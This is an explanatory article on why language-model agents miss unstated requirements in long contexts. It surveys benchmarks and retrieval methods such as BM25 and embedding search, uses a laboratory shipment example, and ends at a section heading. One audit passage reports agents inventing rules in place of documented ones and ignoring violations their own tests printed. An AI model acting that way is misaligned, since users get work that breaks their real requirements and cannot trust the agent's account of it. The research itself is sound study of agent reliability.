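# Why language-model agents miss implicit rules in long contexts while following explicit instructions

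## What implicit rules are and how they reach an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is an LLM that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a file search, a calendar or an email program, reads the result and chooses what to do next. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents write software, operate desktop computers and, in experiments, steer robots. They often do what the instruction spells out, but they do less well with unstated requirements that follow from the situation, especially when the clue is far back in a long text.

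An explicit rule is stated in words that name the action it governs. An implicit rule is just as binding, but the agent has to infer it from clues, examples or knowledge of the field. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes requirements "that users expect but never explicitly state". One of its examples is a request to delete old documents to free up space, where the user expects the agent to keep current projects and files without a backup.

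Suppose a laboratory has an agent that handles its shipments. On Wednesday, a researcher tells it to prepare Thursday's shipment of the March samples and to put today's date in the file name. Far back in the agent's context, among weeks of messages about holidays, invoices and a broken door, a technician mentions that the freezer was off all weekend. The agent fills in the shipping form, puts Wednesday's date in the file name as told, and ships the spoiled samples.

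The rule it missed is that thawed samples are unusable. Laboratory staff wouldn't think to write that down for a colleague. Once the rule applies, its downstream implications are that the agent should stop the shipment, drop the samples from the analysis, arrange new ones and tell the recipient. The agent could easily do one of these and miss the rest, for instance by cancelling the courier but leaving the spoiled samples in the dataset.

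The date rule and the freezer rule differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why the agent missed the freezer rule. The researcher stated the date rule in the request itself and named the action. The clue about the freezer is weeks old and contains none of the request's words, such as "samples", "shipment" or "March". A literal match is a word or phrase that occurs both in the task and in the passage the task depends on. The freezer message and the shipment have only a latent link, which rests on meaning or knowledge. The agent may therefore have failed because of the distance, because of the wording, because it never drew the conclusion, or because it would have overlooked any rule in that position, stated or not. Telling these causes apart takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

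### Three kinds of implicit rule

Implicit rules fall into three kinds, according to where the agent can find them: in a clue worded unlike the task, in behaviour (a person's example or the way the environment responds), or only in its own knowledge of the world. The laboratory story is an example of the first kind. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for this kind. In each task, a good answer depends on a remembered fact, the fact and the request are far apart in wording and topic, and background knowledge connects them. For example, a user mentions owning a cat and, weeks later, asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. The agent has to know that many lilies are toxic to cats, because neither message says so. To keep facts and requests far apart, the researchers scored each pair with two standard measures of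 similarity and discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates as too easy to match. InMind therefore consists of cases chosen to be hard for a search system, and its scores don't estimate how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

The clue can also be less definite than a fact, such as a goal. In Li, Guo and colleagues' *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a user preparing for an important exam wants to avoid distractions, and much later asks about starting a new television series. Several answers would be reasonable, so the benchmark accepts any reply consistent with the earlier goal. This leaves some room for argument about what counts as a failure. InMind has less of that problem because 113 of its 125 tasks are based on a public source that anyone can check.

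Other implicit rules are never stated and show only in the behaviour of a person or the environment. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents watch a video of a person doing a task according to an arbitrary convention, such as rewriting a notification in a particular letter case, and have to work out the convention. The conventions are deliberately odd and each task has three versions of them, so common sense is of little help; without the rule, agents succeeded at most 8% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81.8% of the computer tasks whether it got the rule as a video or in writing, while a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.6% with text and 14.5% with video. The best agents therefore do about as well when shown a rule as when told it, at least when they know that the video is there to teach them something. The laboratory agent is given no such hint about the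 freezer message.

When there is no person to watch, an agent can learn a rule from how the environment responds, because moves that break the rule do not work. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in text-based simulations, including a household where the agent must stand in front of an object before using it and cannot hold two objects at once. No text in the simulation states these rules. An agent that breaks one typically gets the reply "Nothing happened", and many agents then keep repeating moves that cannot work. The equivalent in the laboratory would be a courier's booking form that rejects any frozen shipment that lacks a temperature log, without giving a reason.

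Then there are rules with no trace in the context at all, which the agent has to supply from what it knows about the world. The best-known case spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash a car, the car wash is 50 metres away: walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, sort unstated constraints like this one into five families:

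- presence: the object must be at the destination
- capability: the chosen means cannot do the job
- validity: some precondition does not hold
- scope: the service does not offer what the person needs
- procedure: a required step or time window is missing

Their study also uses a stricter definition of following an unstated rule, in which a model must change its answer when the rule doesn't apply. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the sensible answer, and a model that still recommends driving was choosing the cautious option rather than using the rule. The same test would catch a laboratory agent that cancels every shipment. The recipient would never get thawed samples, but that wouldn't show that the agent understood the need for a freezer.

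*BrainBench* (2026), a collection of commonsense brainteasers, attributes failure on the car wash question to knowledge that the model has but does not use. Because the question is only a line or two long, the model does not have to search an archive or connect distant passages, so the failure must occur after the text has reached the model. Such puzzles therefore help isolate one part of the problem, but they are weak evidence about long contexts.

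These kinds overlap. The freezer message is in the context, but the rule that makes it a reason to stop is not. In the car-wash question, the only clue is the task itself.

### From stored text to action

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text the model can read at a given step: the instruction, tool descriptions, earlier messages, and results of earlier tool calls. The context has a maximum size. An agent that works for hours, or for the same people over months, soon accumulates more text than will fit, so something has to choose which text to include.

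The scaffold is the software around the model that decides what text it sees and runs its tool calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), a technical report on the open-source coding agent OpenDev, uses "scaffolding" only for assembling the agent before the first request and calls the software that runs it afterwards the "harness". Here, "scaffold" covers both, since both affect what the model reads.

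A memory system may lose part of the freezer message when storing it. Many such systems condense conversations into short records instead of keeping the original text. If the record for that Monday mentions only the invoices and the door, the information about the freezer will already be missing when someone asks about a shipment.

If the message survives, the scaffold still has to find it. Scaffolds commonly use a retriever, which ranks stored passages against a query and passes the top few to the model. Many retrievers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, built so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The embedding of a request about shipping the March samples will be close to those of earlier messages about shipping and about samples, but the embedding of a remark about a freezer will probably be further away. Li and colleagues, the InMind team,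 point out that the retriever selects passages before the model has seen anything, although only the model could have recognised the connection.

Some agents search for text themselves. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads certain instruction files at the start and then finds others with ordinary file-search commands: glob, which matches file names, and grep, which finds lines that contain a given string. The model picks the search words, so it can use its knowledge earlier than it can with a retriever. This helps only if the model already has a reason to look for the relevant text. An agent that searches for "March samples" will not find the freezer message, and it would search for "freezer" only if it had already considered how the samples were kept.

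Sometimes the clue is a fact about the world that the agent would have to check, rather than a stored message. In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, a user wants help with captions during a lecture. The sound is going to an Apple TV in the lecture room, and the Apple TV has its own caption settings. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, although a single call to an available tool would have shown them where the sound was going.

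Information that reaches the context may not stay there. When a conversation nears the size limit, the scaffold may run a step called compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and work continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later. The freezer remark is one such detail, because there was no shipment for it to affect on the day the technician wrote it. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes how retrieved evidence can become memory and tool outputs can become later context. A fact left out of one summary may therefore be missing from everything the agent builds on that summary.

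Agents follow instructions less reliably over long sessions, so Bui's software, OpenDev, also inserts short reminders at the moment of decision. This favours explicit rules, because a reminder needs wording to repeat. OpenDev can remind an agent to "put the date in the file name", but it can't do the same for a rule that nobody wrote down unless a designer foresaw the problem.

Even if the message is in the context when the agent fills in the form, it may receive almost no weight. Most language models today are transformers, which use attention to weigh the earlier tokens when computing the next one, drawing more on some than on others. Anthropic describes the context as using up an "attention budget" because each token can relate to every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. The budget is a metaphor, not a measured quantity, but it fits Anthropic's observation that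 models recall information less accurately as the context grows.

After attending to the relevant text, the agent has to draw inferences from it. The freezer was off all weekend, so its contents thawed, including the March samples. Thawed samples are unusable, so Thursday's box would hold unusable samples. Each unstated step needed to connect one text with the other is a latent hop. The agent has to make several of these hops even though its instructions don't tell it to think about freezers. It can recognize the four downstream implications only after making them.

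The last step is action, which can fail even when the agent has understood the rule. On the robot tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about the rule correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. Much of that gap may come from the difficulty of steering two robot arms through a screen, which has nothing to do with rules, so the figures should not be generalized to office work. They do show that a correct answer about a rule is poor evidence that the agent will follow it.

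Real agents fail at more than one of these points. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found agents acting on details they had assumed instead of observed, overlooking information they could have gathered, and failing to use evidence a tool had already returned. A better retriever would not fix the last of these failures.

### Five explanations

Five explanations of the failure are in play, and an agent may well suffer from several of them.

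The first explanation is that the failure occurs during search, because systems that match wording don't retrieve the freezer message. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test of memory for implicit cues, supports this with evidence that the main bottleneck is preserving and retrieving such cues. The second is that the message is in the context, but passages that repeat the task's words get more attention than a passage related to the task only in meaning. The third is that the model reads about the freezer but doesn't work out what follows. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) is consistent with this, since agents given exactly the memories they needed still made mistakes in combining and applying them. The fourth is that when the model chooses an action, habits from training and striking details outweigh the rule, much as the figure of 50 metres outweighs the need to bring the car in *Would You Walk to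 the Car Wash?* (2026). The fifth is more sceptical and holds that stated rules can also get lost at any of these steps, which is why OpenDev needs its reminders, so being unstated may not be what makes a rule fail.

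## How often agents miss unstated requirements

Implicit Intelligence (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) measures how often agents meet requirements that the user left unsaid. The benchmark has 205 short scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Of the 16 models tested, the best was OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, which met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios.

In each scenario, the agent receives an ordinary request, such as turning on captions or sharing some photos, and a list of three to five apps, settings or devices, each with two to four possible actions. It doesn't see what state they are in, so it has to use an action to find out, for instance, how loud the sound is. It can't ask the user anything. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, simulates the phone by reading a file that describes the whole scenario and responding to each action accordingly. The file includes execution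 rules that the agent never sees, which describe preconditions and side effects, for example that changing a certain setting pauses the music.

When the agent declares the task complete, or after 50 steps, another model checks the run against a list of criteria, usually three to five. The agent passes the scenario only if it meets all of them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also report the average share of criteria met. The table gives the pass rate and this average for the six models they tested both with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason for longer before it acts.

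| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of criteria met | Change in scenarios passed with extended thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 59.8% | −0.5 |

GPT-5.2-pro passed 48.3% of scenarios but met 72.7% of criteria on average, so many of its failures were partial. These figures imply that it met about 47% of the criteria in the scenarios it failed. If it had met each criterion independently with a 72.7% chance, it would have passed only about 28% of scenarios with four criteria. Its actual pass rate was much higher, so it tended either to meet all the criteria in a scenario or to miss a good part of them. But some criteria only check that the agent did what the user explicitly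 asked, so 72.7% probably overstates how many of the unstated requirements it met.

### Sharing a pair of AirPods

In one of the scenarios, a single unstated fact leads to several requirements. A user is listening to a podcast and asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen with one earbud each. The colleague's AirPods have never been paired with this phone.

The unstated fact is that earbuds play stereo, with the left channel in one ear and the right channel in the other. With one earbud each, the two listeners would each hear only one channel. The agent therefore has to do three things that the user didn't mention:

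- Turn on mono audio, which mixes both channels into both earbuds.
- Centre the balance. The slider is at 0.85, where 0 is fully left and 1 is fully right, so whoever has the left earbud would hear the podcast much more quietly. The colleague's AirPods inherit this setting when they connect.
- Press play again, because turning on mono audio pauses the podcast. This is one of the hidden execution rules.

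The checklist has four criteria: the colleague's AirPods are connected, mono audio is on, the balance is roughly central and the podcast is playing. An agent that only pairs and connects the AirPods meets two of them, since the podcast keeps playing through the new device. An agent that also turns on mono audio and then stops still meets only two, because it leaves the podcast paused. The second agent arguably leaves the user worse off, although it showed more knowledge of earbuds.

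In the run Sirdeshmukh and Wetter published, GPT-5 met all four criteria in eight actions. After connecting the AirPods, it read the audio settings, which included the mono setting and the skewed balance. It fixed both and restarted the podcast. Across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance. Most agents evidently knew why sharing earbuds is a problem but failed to work out everything that followed from it. Each extra implication is another chance to make a mistake, which is the subject of the third explanation.

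### How the agents failed

To find out what went wrong more generally, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met some but not all of the criteria. They focused on cases where the agent could have discovered the missing information and found three patterns.

Agents often explored too little before acting. They failed to check the destination in 73% of scenarios like the captions request from the previous section, where the sound was going to an Apple TV. Agents also skipped checks before irreversible or risky actions. When a user asked to archive old documents, 68% of agents didn't check each file's review status, so they archived documents that were still waiting for legal review.

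Other agents found the right feature but configured only part of it. In one scenario, a user at a theatre rehearsal wants their phone to flash when somebody calls. The phone is in silent mode, where the flash works only if another setting is also on. In 67% of the scenarios with such alerts, agents turned on the flash but left the other setting off, so the phone would not have flashed.

Agents also left temporary changes in place. One user wanted less motion on the screen during a video-editing session, which the calendar showed would end in two hours. The agents reduced the motion but didn't arrange to restore it. In 64% of requests that implied a time limit, agents made no plan to undo the change. This failure is harder to judge than the others because the agent has to guess from the phrasing that the user wants the change only temporarily.

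All these percentages describe what happens in runs that went wrong somewhere. They shouldn't be read as failure rates for agents in general.

Extended thinking made little difference. Score changes ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.5, well within the uncertainty of six or seven points on each model's score. This is probably in part because many failures came from information the agent never looked up. An agent can't deduce that the balance is at 0.85 if it hasn't read the setting, although more reasoning could in principle lead it to check.

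### Limits of the benchmark

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty, so the 48.3% pass rate doesn't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. One language model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model revised the scenario to make the next attempt fail. It was also instructed to write scenarios in which wrong actions go through without a warning, so that the agent would carry on to the end. Human reviewers then checked that the requirements were reasonable and discoverable. Finally, a scenario stayed in the benchmark only if at least one frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) scored 70% or less on it and at least one other met every criterion.

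Because of this selection, at least one frontier model had completely solved each scenario, so none was beyond that generation of models. Yet no single model passed even half of the scenarios, so the ability to infer the requirements existed but was unreliable.

Some unstated requirements are debatable. In one scenario, the phone's language is Swahili, which its live captions don't support, and the agent is supposed to choose British English because the phone's region is Kenya. Agents missed this requirement in 88% of applicable cases. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the scenario may test knowledge of the iPhone more than inference.

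The scenarios are also short. Each has at most five apps or devices, with a handful of actions for each, so the agent has little text to search and nothing from weeks ago to remember. GPT-5 needed only eight actions for the AirPods. Context length therefore can't explain these failures, nor can a retriever that overlooked an old message, though a long context may add further difficulties.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with the same tasks when the requirements are stated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter compare their scores with the near-perfect results of the same generation of models on established reasoning benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain different tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter never test whether an agent centres the balance when told to. Their results alone therefore can't show that agents would have met the same requirements if the user had stated them.

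### The same task with and without the requirements

Two studies from October 2026 make that comparison. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements and two versions of the instruction. The full version states all five requirements. The partial version comes from a simulated user who understands only some of the problem, and it covers at most two requirements and often none. Both versions use the same files, tools and grading. The agent can discover every missing requirement from the project's code and records, or by running experiments.

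The paper's running example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks for a module that retries the payment. But the shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. A module that simply retries will charge customers twice. The unstated requirement is to charge each order exactly once.

On their first submission, the eight frontier models in the study completed 61% to 83% of the tasks with the full instruction and 3% to 28% with the partial instruction. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The drop looks steeper because, as in Implicit Intelligence, an agent must meet all the requirements to succeed. The share of individual requirements that GPT-5.6-Sol met fell less, from 88.8% to 48.8%.

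The partial instruction can mislead the agent as well as leave out information, because the simulated user may be wrong about the cause of the problem. This makes the comparison less clear, though probably not by much. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs and attributed only 10 mainly to the agent following a user's mistaken belief despite contrary records. In 25 runs, the agent invented a rule in place of one documented in the project. In another 21, the agent's own test printed the violation and the agent changed nothing. These agents already had the evidence, so better search wouldn't have prevented the failures.

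The kind of requirement also mattered. With the partial instruction, the frontier models kept 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a violated software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the program, while violating a research requirement, such as a proper control, produces no error message, so the agent has to find the requirement in the records. The freezer message in the laboratory story is closer to the research case, because the shipping form will accept the spoiled samples without showing an error.

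Part of the failure comes from how the agent understands its job. In a control condition, Liu and colleagues told the models to treat the instruction as the complete specification. Telling them instead to treat it as evidence of what the user needed raised the share of requirements met at the first submission by 16 to 34 points. This hint named none of the missing requirements, and every frontier model still scored far below its result with the full instruction.

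*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. FDE stands for forward-deployed engineer, someone a technology company sends to work inside a customer's organisation. Experts turned 20 real projects, from hospital triage to logistics claims, into simulations with staff the agent can question. The score measures how much the agent improves the customer's own results, from 0 for leaving the system unchanged to 1 for matching the experts' solution.

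When the instruction included the rules and constraints, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.82, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.74 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.73. When it stated the problem clearly but left out the rules, they scored 0.62, 0.45 and 0.39. The average drop was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.39. Making the request vague and then pointing it at the wrong problem lowered these three models' scores by only another 0.04, which could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues had expected a badly framed request to lower scores the most.

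Part of the 0.28 difference comes from a deduction rather than worse work. The benchmark takes off points for taking up the staff's time, and agents had to ask more questions when they lacked the rules. Before this deduction, the three models scored between 0.81 and 0.90 with the rules and between 0.63 and 0.80 without them. Nobody told the agents about the deduction, but the customer's documents hinted that some people had little patience for questions. Asking too many was therefore partly a failure to notice an unstated requirement. The fuller instruction also explained how the result would be scored, which may have helped the agents.

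Both benchmarks contain tasks built so that omitted requirements matter. In FDE-Gym, for example, an agent that does exactly what the instruction says scores at most 0.2, unless the instruction is already correct and complete. We therefore can't expect a drop of the same size on ordinary requests, many of which omit nothing important. But because these studies change the instruction while keeping the task the same, they give much better evidence than Implicit Intelligence that omitting requirements causes failures.

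Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, 52% could have been inferred from the project. These figures suggest that unstated requirements are a normal part of the work, although they cover only programming and measure omissions by users rather than failures by agents.

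### How much does stating a requirement help?

The benefit of spelling out a requirement varies widely. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user's preferences don't settle what to do, found a very large one. With the study's standard instructions, 50.79% of GPT-6 Astra's responses passed the automatic check, compared with 94.40% when the instructions spelled out what a response had to contain. Under the standard instructions, the model had often picked the right kind of response but left out something the check required, such as a sufficiently specific question.

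*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Across eight models, stating the requirements for a usable reply lowered the failure rate from 0.52 to 0.43. A notice about the reader, which might have let a model infer some of those requirements, left the rate at 0.50, not a significant change. Stating the requirements therefore worked better than hinting at them, but most of the failures remained. The fifth explanation covers stated rules that agents still break.

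A badly designed test can also exaggerate the gap between stated and unstated requirements. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) removed details from 49 short programming problems and tested whether models satisfied them anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed tests of the stated requirements 5.7% of the time and tests of the hidden ones between 15% and 43% of the time. But some of the hidden details were impossible to guess. In one problem, the function must swap upper and lower case, and the hidden requirement is to reverse the text if it contains no letters, which an experienced programmer would also miss. The failure rates for hidden requirements therefore include both missed implicit rules and missed details that no agent could have inferred.

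### Rules in attachments and old code

Agents don't always do worse when they have to infer the rule. *AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial agents on 104 everyday tasks, about a quarter of which require the agent to infer a rule from an attached file. In one of these, the agent has to prepare slides about scientific articles in the style of an existing presentation, which has a picture for each article and the citation in the bottom left corner. Genspark, one of the four agents, left out a citation.

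The scores reported by Chen, Wu and colleagues don't support their claim that inferring implicit conditions is the weakest ability of current agents. The four agents averaged about 0.61 on tasks with implicit rules and about 0.59 on tasks with an explicit step-by-step procedure. These are different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stating a rule. The attachment may also have helped, since its presence suggests there is something to find, as does the video in the ICLWorld experiments.

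Rules buried in a large body of material seem easier to miss. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, translated 12 features of a shopping-centre management program from Visual Basic 6 into C#. Before the test, one of the researchers listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new version had to preserve. The agent reproduced 70% of them overall, but the share fell from 92% in the simplest features to 47% in the two most complex.

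According to Alves and colleagues, the agent kept checks that the old code declared explicitly but lost rules that took effect indirectly. One such rule removed electricity from a list of consumption types when a parameter called NaoEnergia ("not energy") was switched on. Another prevented users from deleting certain codes, one of which the program loaded from its database at startup. In two features, the agent dropped the condition that an item's number must be greater than zero, which filtered out invalid records in the old program. All of these rules were in the code the agent was given, but nothing labelled them as rules.

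The errors fit this account. Of the 100 items the agent failed to reproduce, Alves and colleagues classified only six as bad implementations. Nearly all the others were missing altogether, including whole supporting modules such as report generation and email notifications. So when the agent dealt with a rule, it usually got it right.

However, Alves and colleagues didn't count how many explicit and implicit rules survived, so their conclusion rests on examples. The rules' position in the code could also explain the losses. The agent did well when the rules sat together in the program's main classes and badly when they were scattered through the code for on-screen forms. Many of the lost rules were both indirect and scattered, and a study of 12 features can't separate the two effects. An explicit check in an obscure form might have been lost just as easily.

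### Evidence from longer and less controlled work

*π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants on work that runs over several sessions, which is closer to the long contexts of the laboratory story. Some agents treated the latest message as a self-contained request even though the task depended on earlier sessions. Agents also often gave a plausible answer to the explicit request but didn't meet preferences or formatting requirements until the user stated them. *NormAct* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated physical tasks, where three planning systems didn't reliably follow unstated social norms unless something prompted them to.

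In workplaces, unstated rules often concern how people work together. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes capable agents that misunderstood their teams' norms, so people had to spend time correcting them. One agent treated an executive as someone who personally handles incoming problems, apparently because the executive was in the group. Participants also worried that an agent with shared memory would repeat something from a 20-person chat in one with 1,500 people. The study doesn't report a failure rate, but nobody chose these incidents to make a particular model fail.

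## First explanation: the search system never delivers the rule

An agent can't act on a message that never reaches its context. If the retriever leaves out the freezer message, the model will miss the problem however well it reasons.

### Keyword search

BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Researchers still use it as a baseline, and many search systems include it. For each query word t that occurs in a document d, it adds an amount to the document's score:

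score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length in words and L is the average length in the archive. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much a document gains by repeating a word. The constant b, often 0.75, sets how strongly the formula penalises long documents. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a common version, where N is the number of documents and n is the number containing the word, it is:

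IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose the laboratory's archive holds 1,000 messages that average 12 words, and the query is "Prepare Thursday's shipment of the March samples". The system ignores "of" and "the", as many systems do with very common words. "Samples" occurs in 100 messages, "March" in 50 and "shipment" in 20, which gives them IDF values of 2.30, 2.99 and 3.89. The table shows the scores of three messages, each 12 words long.

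| Message | Matching words | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| "The March samples are in rack four, next to the April samples." | March, samples (twice) | 2.99 + 3.16 = 6.15 |
| "The courier now collects every shipment at noon instead of two o'clock." | shipment | 3.89 |
| "The freezer was off all weekend, but it's running again this morning." | none | 0 |

These messages have average length, so the length penalty has no effect and a word that occurs once adds exactly its IDF to the score. "Samples" occurs twice in the first message, which raises its contribution only from 2.30 to 3.16.

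The freezer message scores zero whatever the values of k₁ and b, because it contains none of the query's words. At least 100 messages contain "samples" and score above zero, so the freezer message can't rank higher than 101st. A retriever that returns the top five messages, or even the top 50, will leave it out.

### Embedding search

With embeddings, a message can match a query without sharing any words with it. The retriever usually compares the embeddings, or vectors, of the query and each document by cosine similarity:

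cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only the angle between them, so the result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The retriever then returns the k documents with the highest similarity. A message may be fairly similar to the query and still be left out because k others are more similar, and a laboratory's archive will have many messages about shipments and samples.

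Embeddings work well with paraphrases because developers train them on pairs of texts that belong together, moving the vectors of each pair closer, so "specimens" and "samples" end up near each other. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) replaced the key words in a small document collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of an embedding model from the Qwen3 family fell by 38.9%.

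The freezer message isn't a paraphrase of anything in the request. The retriever normally computes document vectors before any query arrives, so the embedding model never processes the message and the request together. For the message's vector to lie near the request's, the model would have to encode in advance, in a single list of numbers, what the failure means for the samples, the enzymes, the repair contract and the electricity bill.

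*ImpliRet* (2025) tests this situation, in which the reader has to infer a fact from the document. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: the query is for a bag that costs $1,600, and the document lists one bag at $2,000 and another as 20% cheaper. The best retriever in ImpliRet scored 14.91 out of 100 on nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. With a single relevant document, nDCG@10 is 100 if that document comes first, 63 if second, 29 if tenth and 0 if lower. Language models generated ImpliRet's documents from templates, so real messages may be easier or harder. But the inferences are short, so complicated reasoning can't explain such low scores.

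### Is there a theoretical limit?

Weller and colleagues also proved that a single vector per document can't serve every possible request. Suppose an archive has n documents and, for any set of k of them, some query should return exactly that set. Suppose also that the documents in the set must beat all others by a similarity gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of entries in each vector, d, must satisfy:

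d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The bound follows because two queries that return different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

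Weller and colleagues tested this in practice with LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct answers from a pool of 46 people, and almost every possible pair in that pool is the answer to some query. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results, while BM25 found nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given the 46 relevant descriptions and all 1,000 queries at once.

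The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 descriptions if an algorithm places the vectors freely, yet models with thousands of dimensions still failed on them. For sets of a fixed size, the bound grows only logarithmically with the archive's size. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) similarly concludes that the best possible embeddings need a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

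The weak point may be the query vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and searched for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while the query vectors from trained models rarely retrieved more than half. The researchers used the correct answers to find the best vectors, so the results don't prove that any model could learn to produce them. They also constructed a task where a small network could produce ideal query vectors, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network.

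LIMIT is often a poor guide to implicit rules. Its queries share their key word with the right documents, so BM25 does very well, and the benchmark is hard because of the number of combinations of documents. The shipment request instead requires finding one particular message that shares no words with it. LIMIT shows that embedding search can fail on very simple requests, but it provides little evidence about inference.

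Storing several vectors per text, typically one for each token, makes retrieval more flexible. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that a modest set of vectors can represent some rankings that would require an exponentially large single vector. Multiple vectors help on LIMIT, where the retriever can match individual query words to document words. They should help less with the freezer example, where no words match.

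### Search that needs reasoning

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) tests retrieval on queries where finding the right document takes reasoning. It has about 1,400 real queries, mainly from question-and-answer sites, programming exercises and mathematics competitions. In one, somebody asks why a tree that has been cut into logs grows normal stems, and a relevant document explains meristems, the plant tissue that produces new growth. An embedding model that led a standard retrieval leaderboard with a score of 59.0 reached only 18.3 on BRIGHT, and BM25 scored 14.5.

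BM25's score rose to 27.0 when the system searched with GPT-4's reasoning about the query instead of the query itself. This was higher than any embedding model scored on the original queries at the time. The formula hadn't changed, but GPT-4's reasoning contained words that also occurred in the right documents. The same would work in the laboratory. If a model added "the samples must have stayed in a working freezer" to the shipment request, and five messages in the archive contained "freezer", the freezer message would gain 5.20 points. It would overtake the courier message and come close to the one about rack four.

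Scores on BRIGHT have improved a lot since then. Wei and colleagues' spring 2026 survey lists 38.1 as the best result for a single retriever and 63.4 as the best for a system with several steps. That system, INF-X-Retriever (2025), rewrites the query to bring out what the person needs before it searches. AURA, the system in *Learning When to Think* (2026), reasons inside the retriever and scored 34.7 in October 2026. In the same comparison, the best retriever without reasoning scored 28.9, and the best with queries expanded by GPT-4 scored 32.1. Small differences between papers mean little because published results come from different training and evaluation methods, as *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) notes about its own table.

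These gains show that much of the difficulty lies in choosing what to search for, and that a language model can help. But BRIGHT's queries describe a problem in some detail, which gives the model something to reason about. A routine request like "Prepare Thursday's shipment of the March samples" contains no sign that anything is wrong.

### When the agent does the searching

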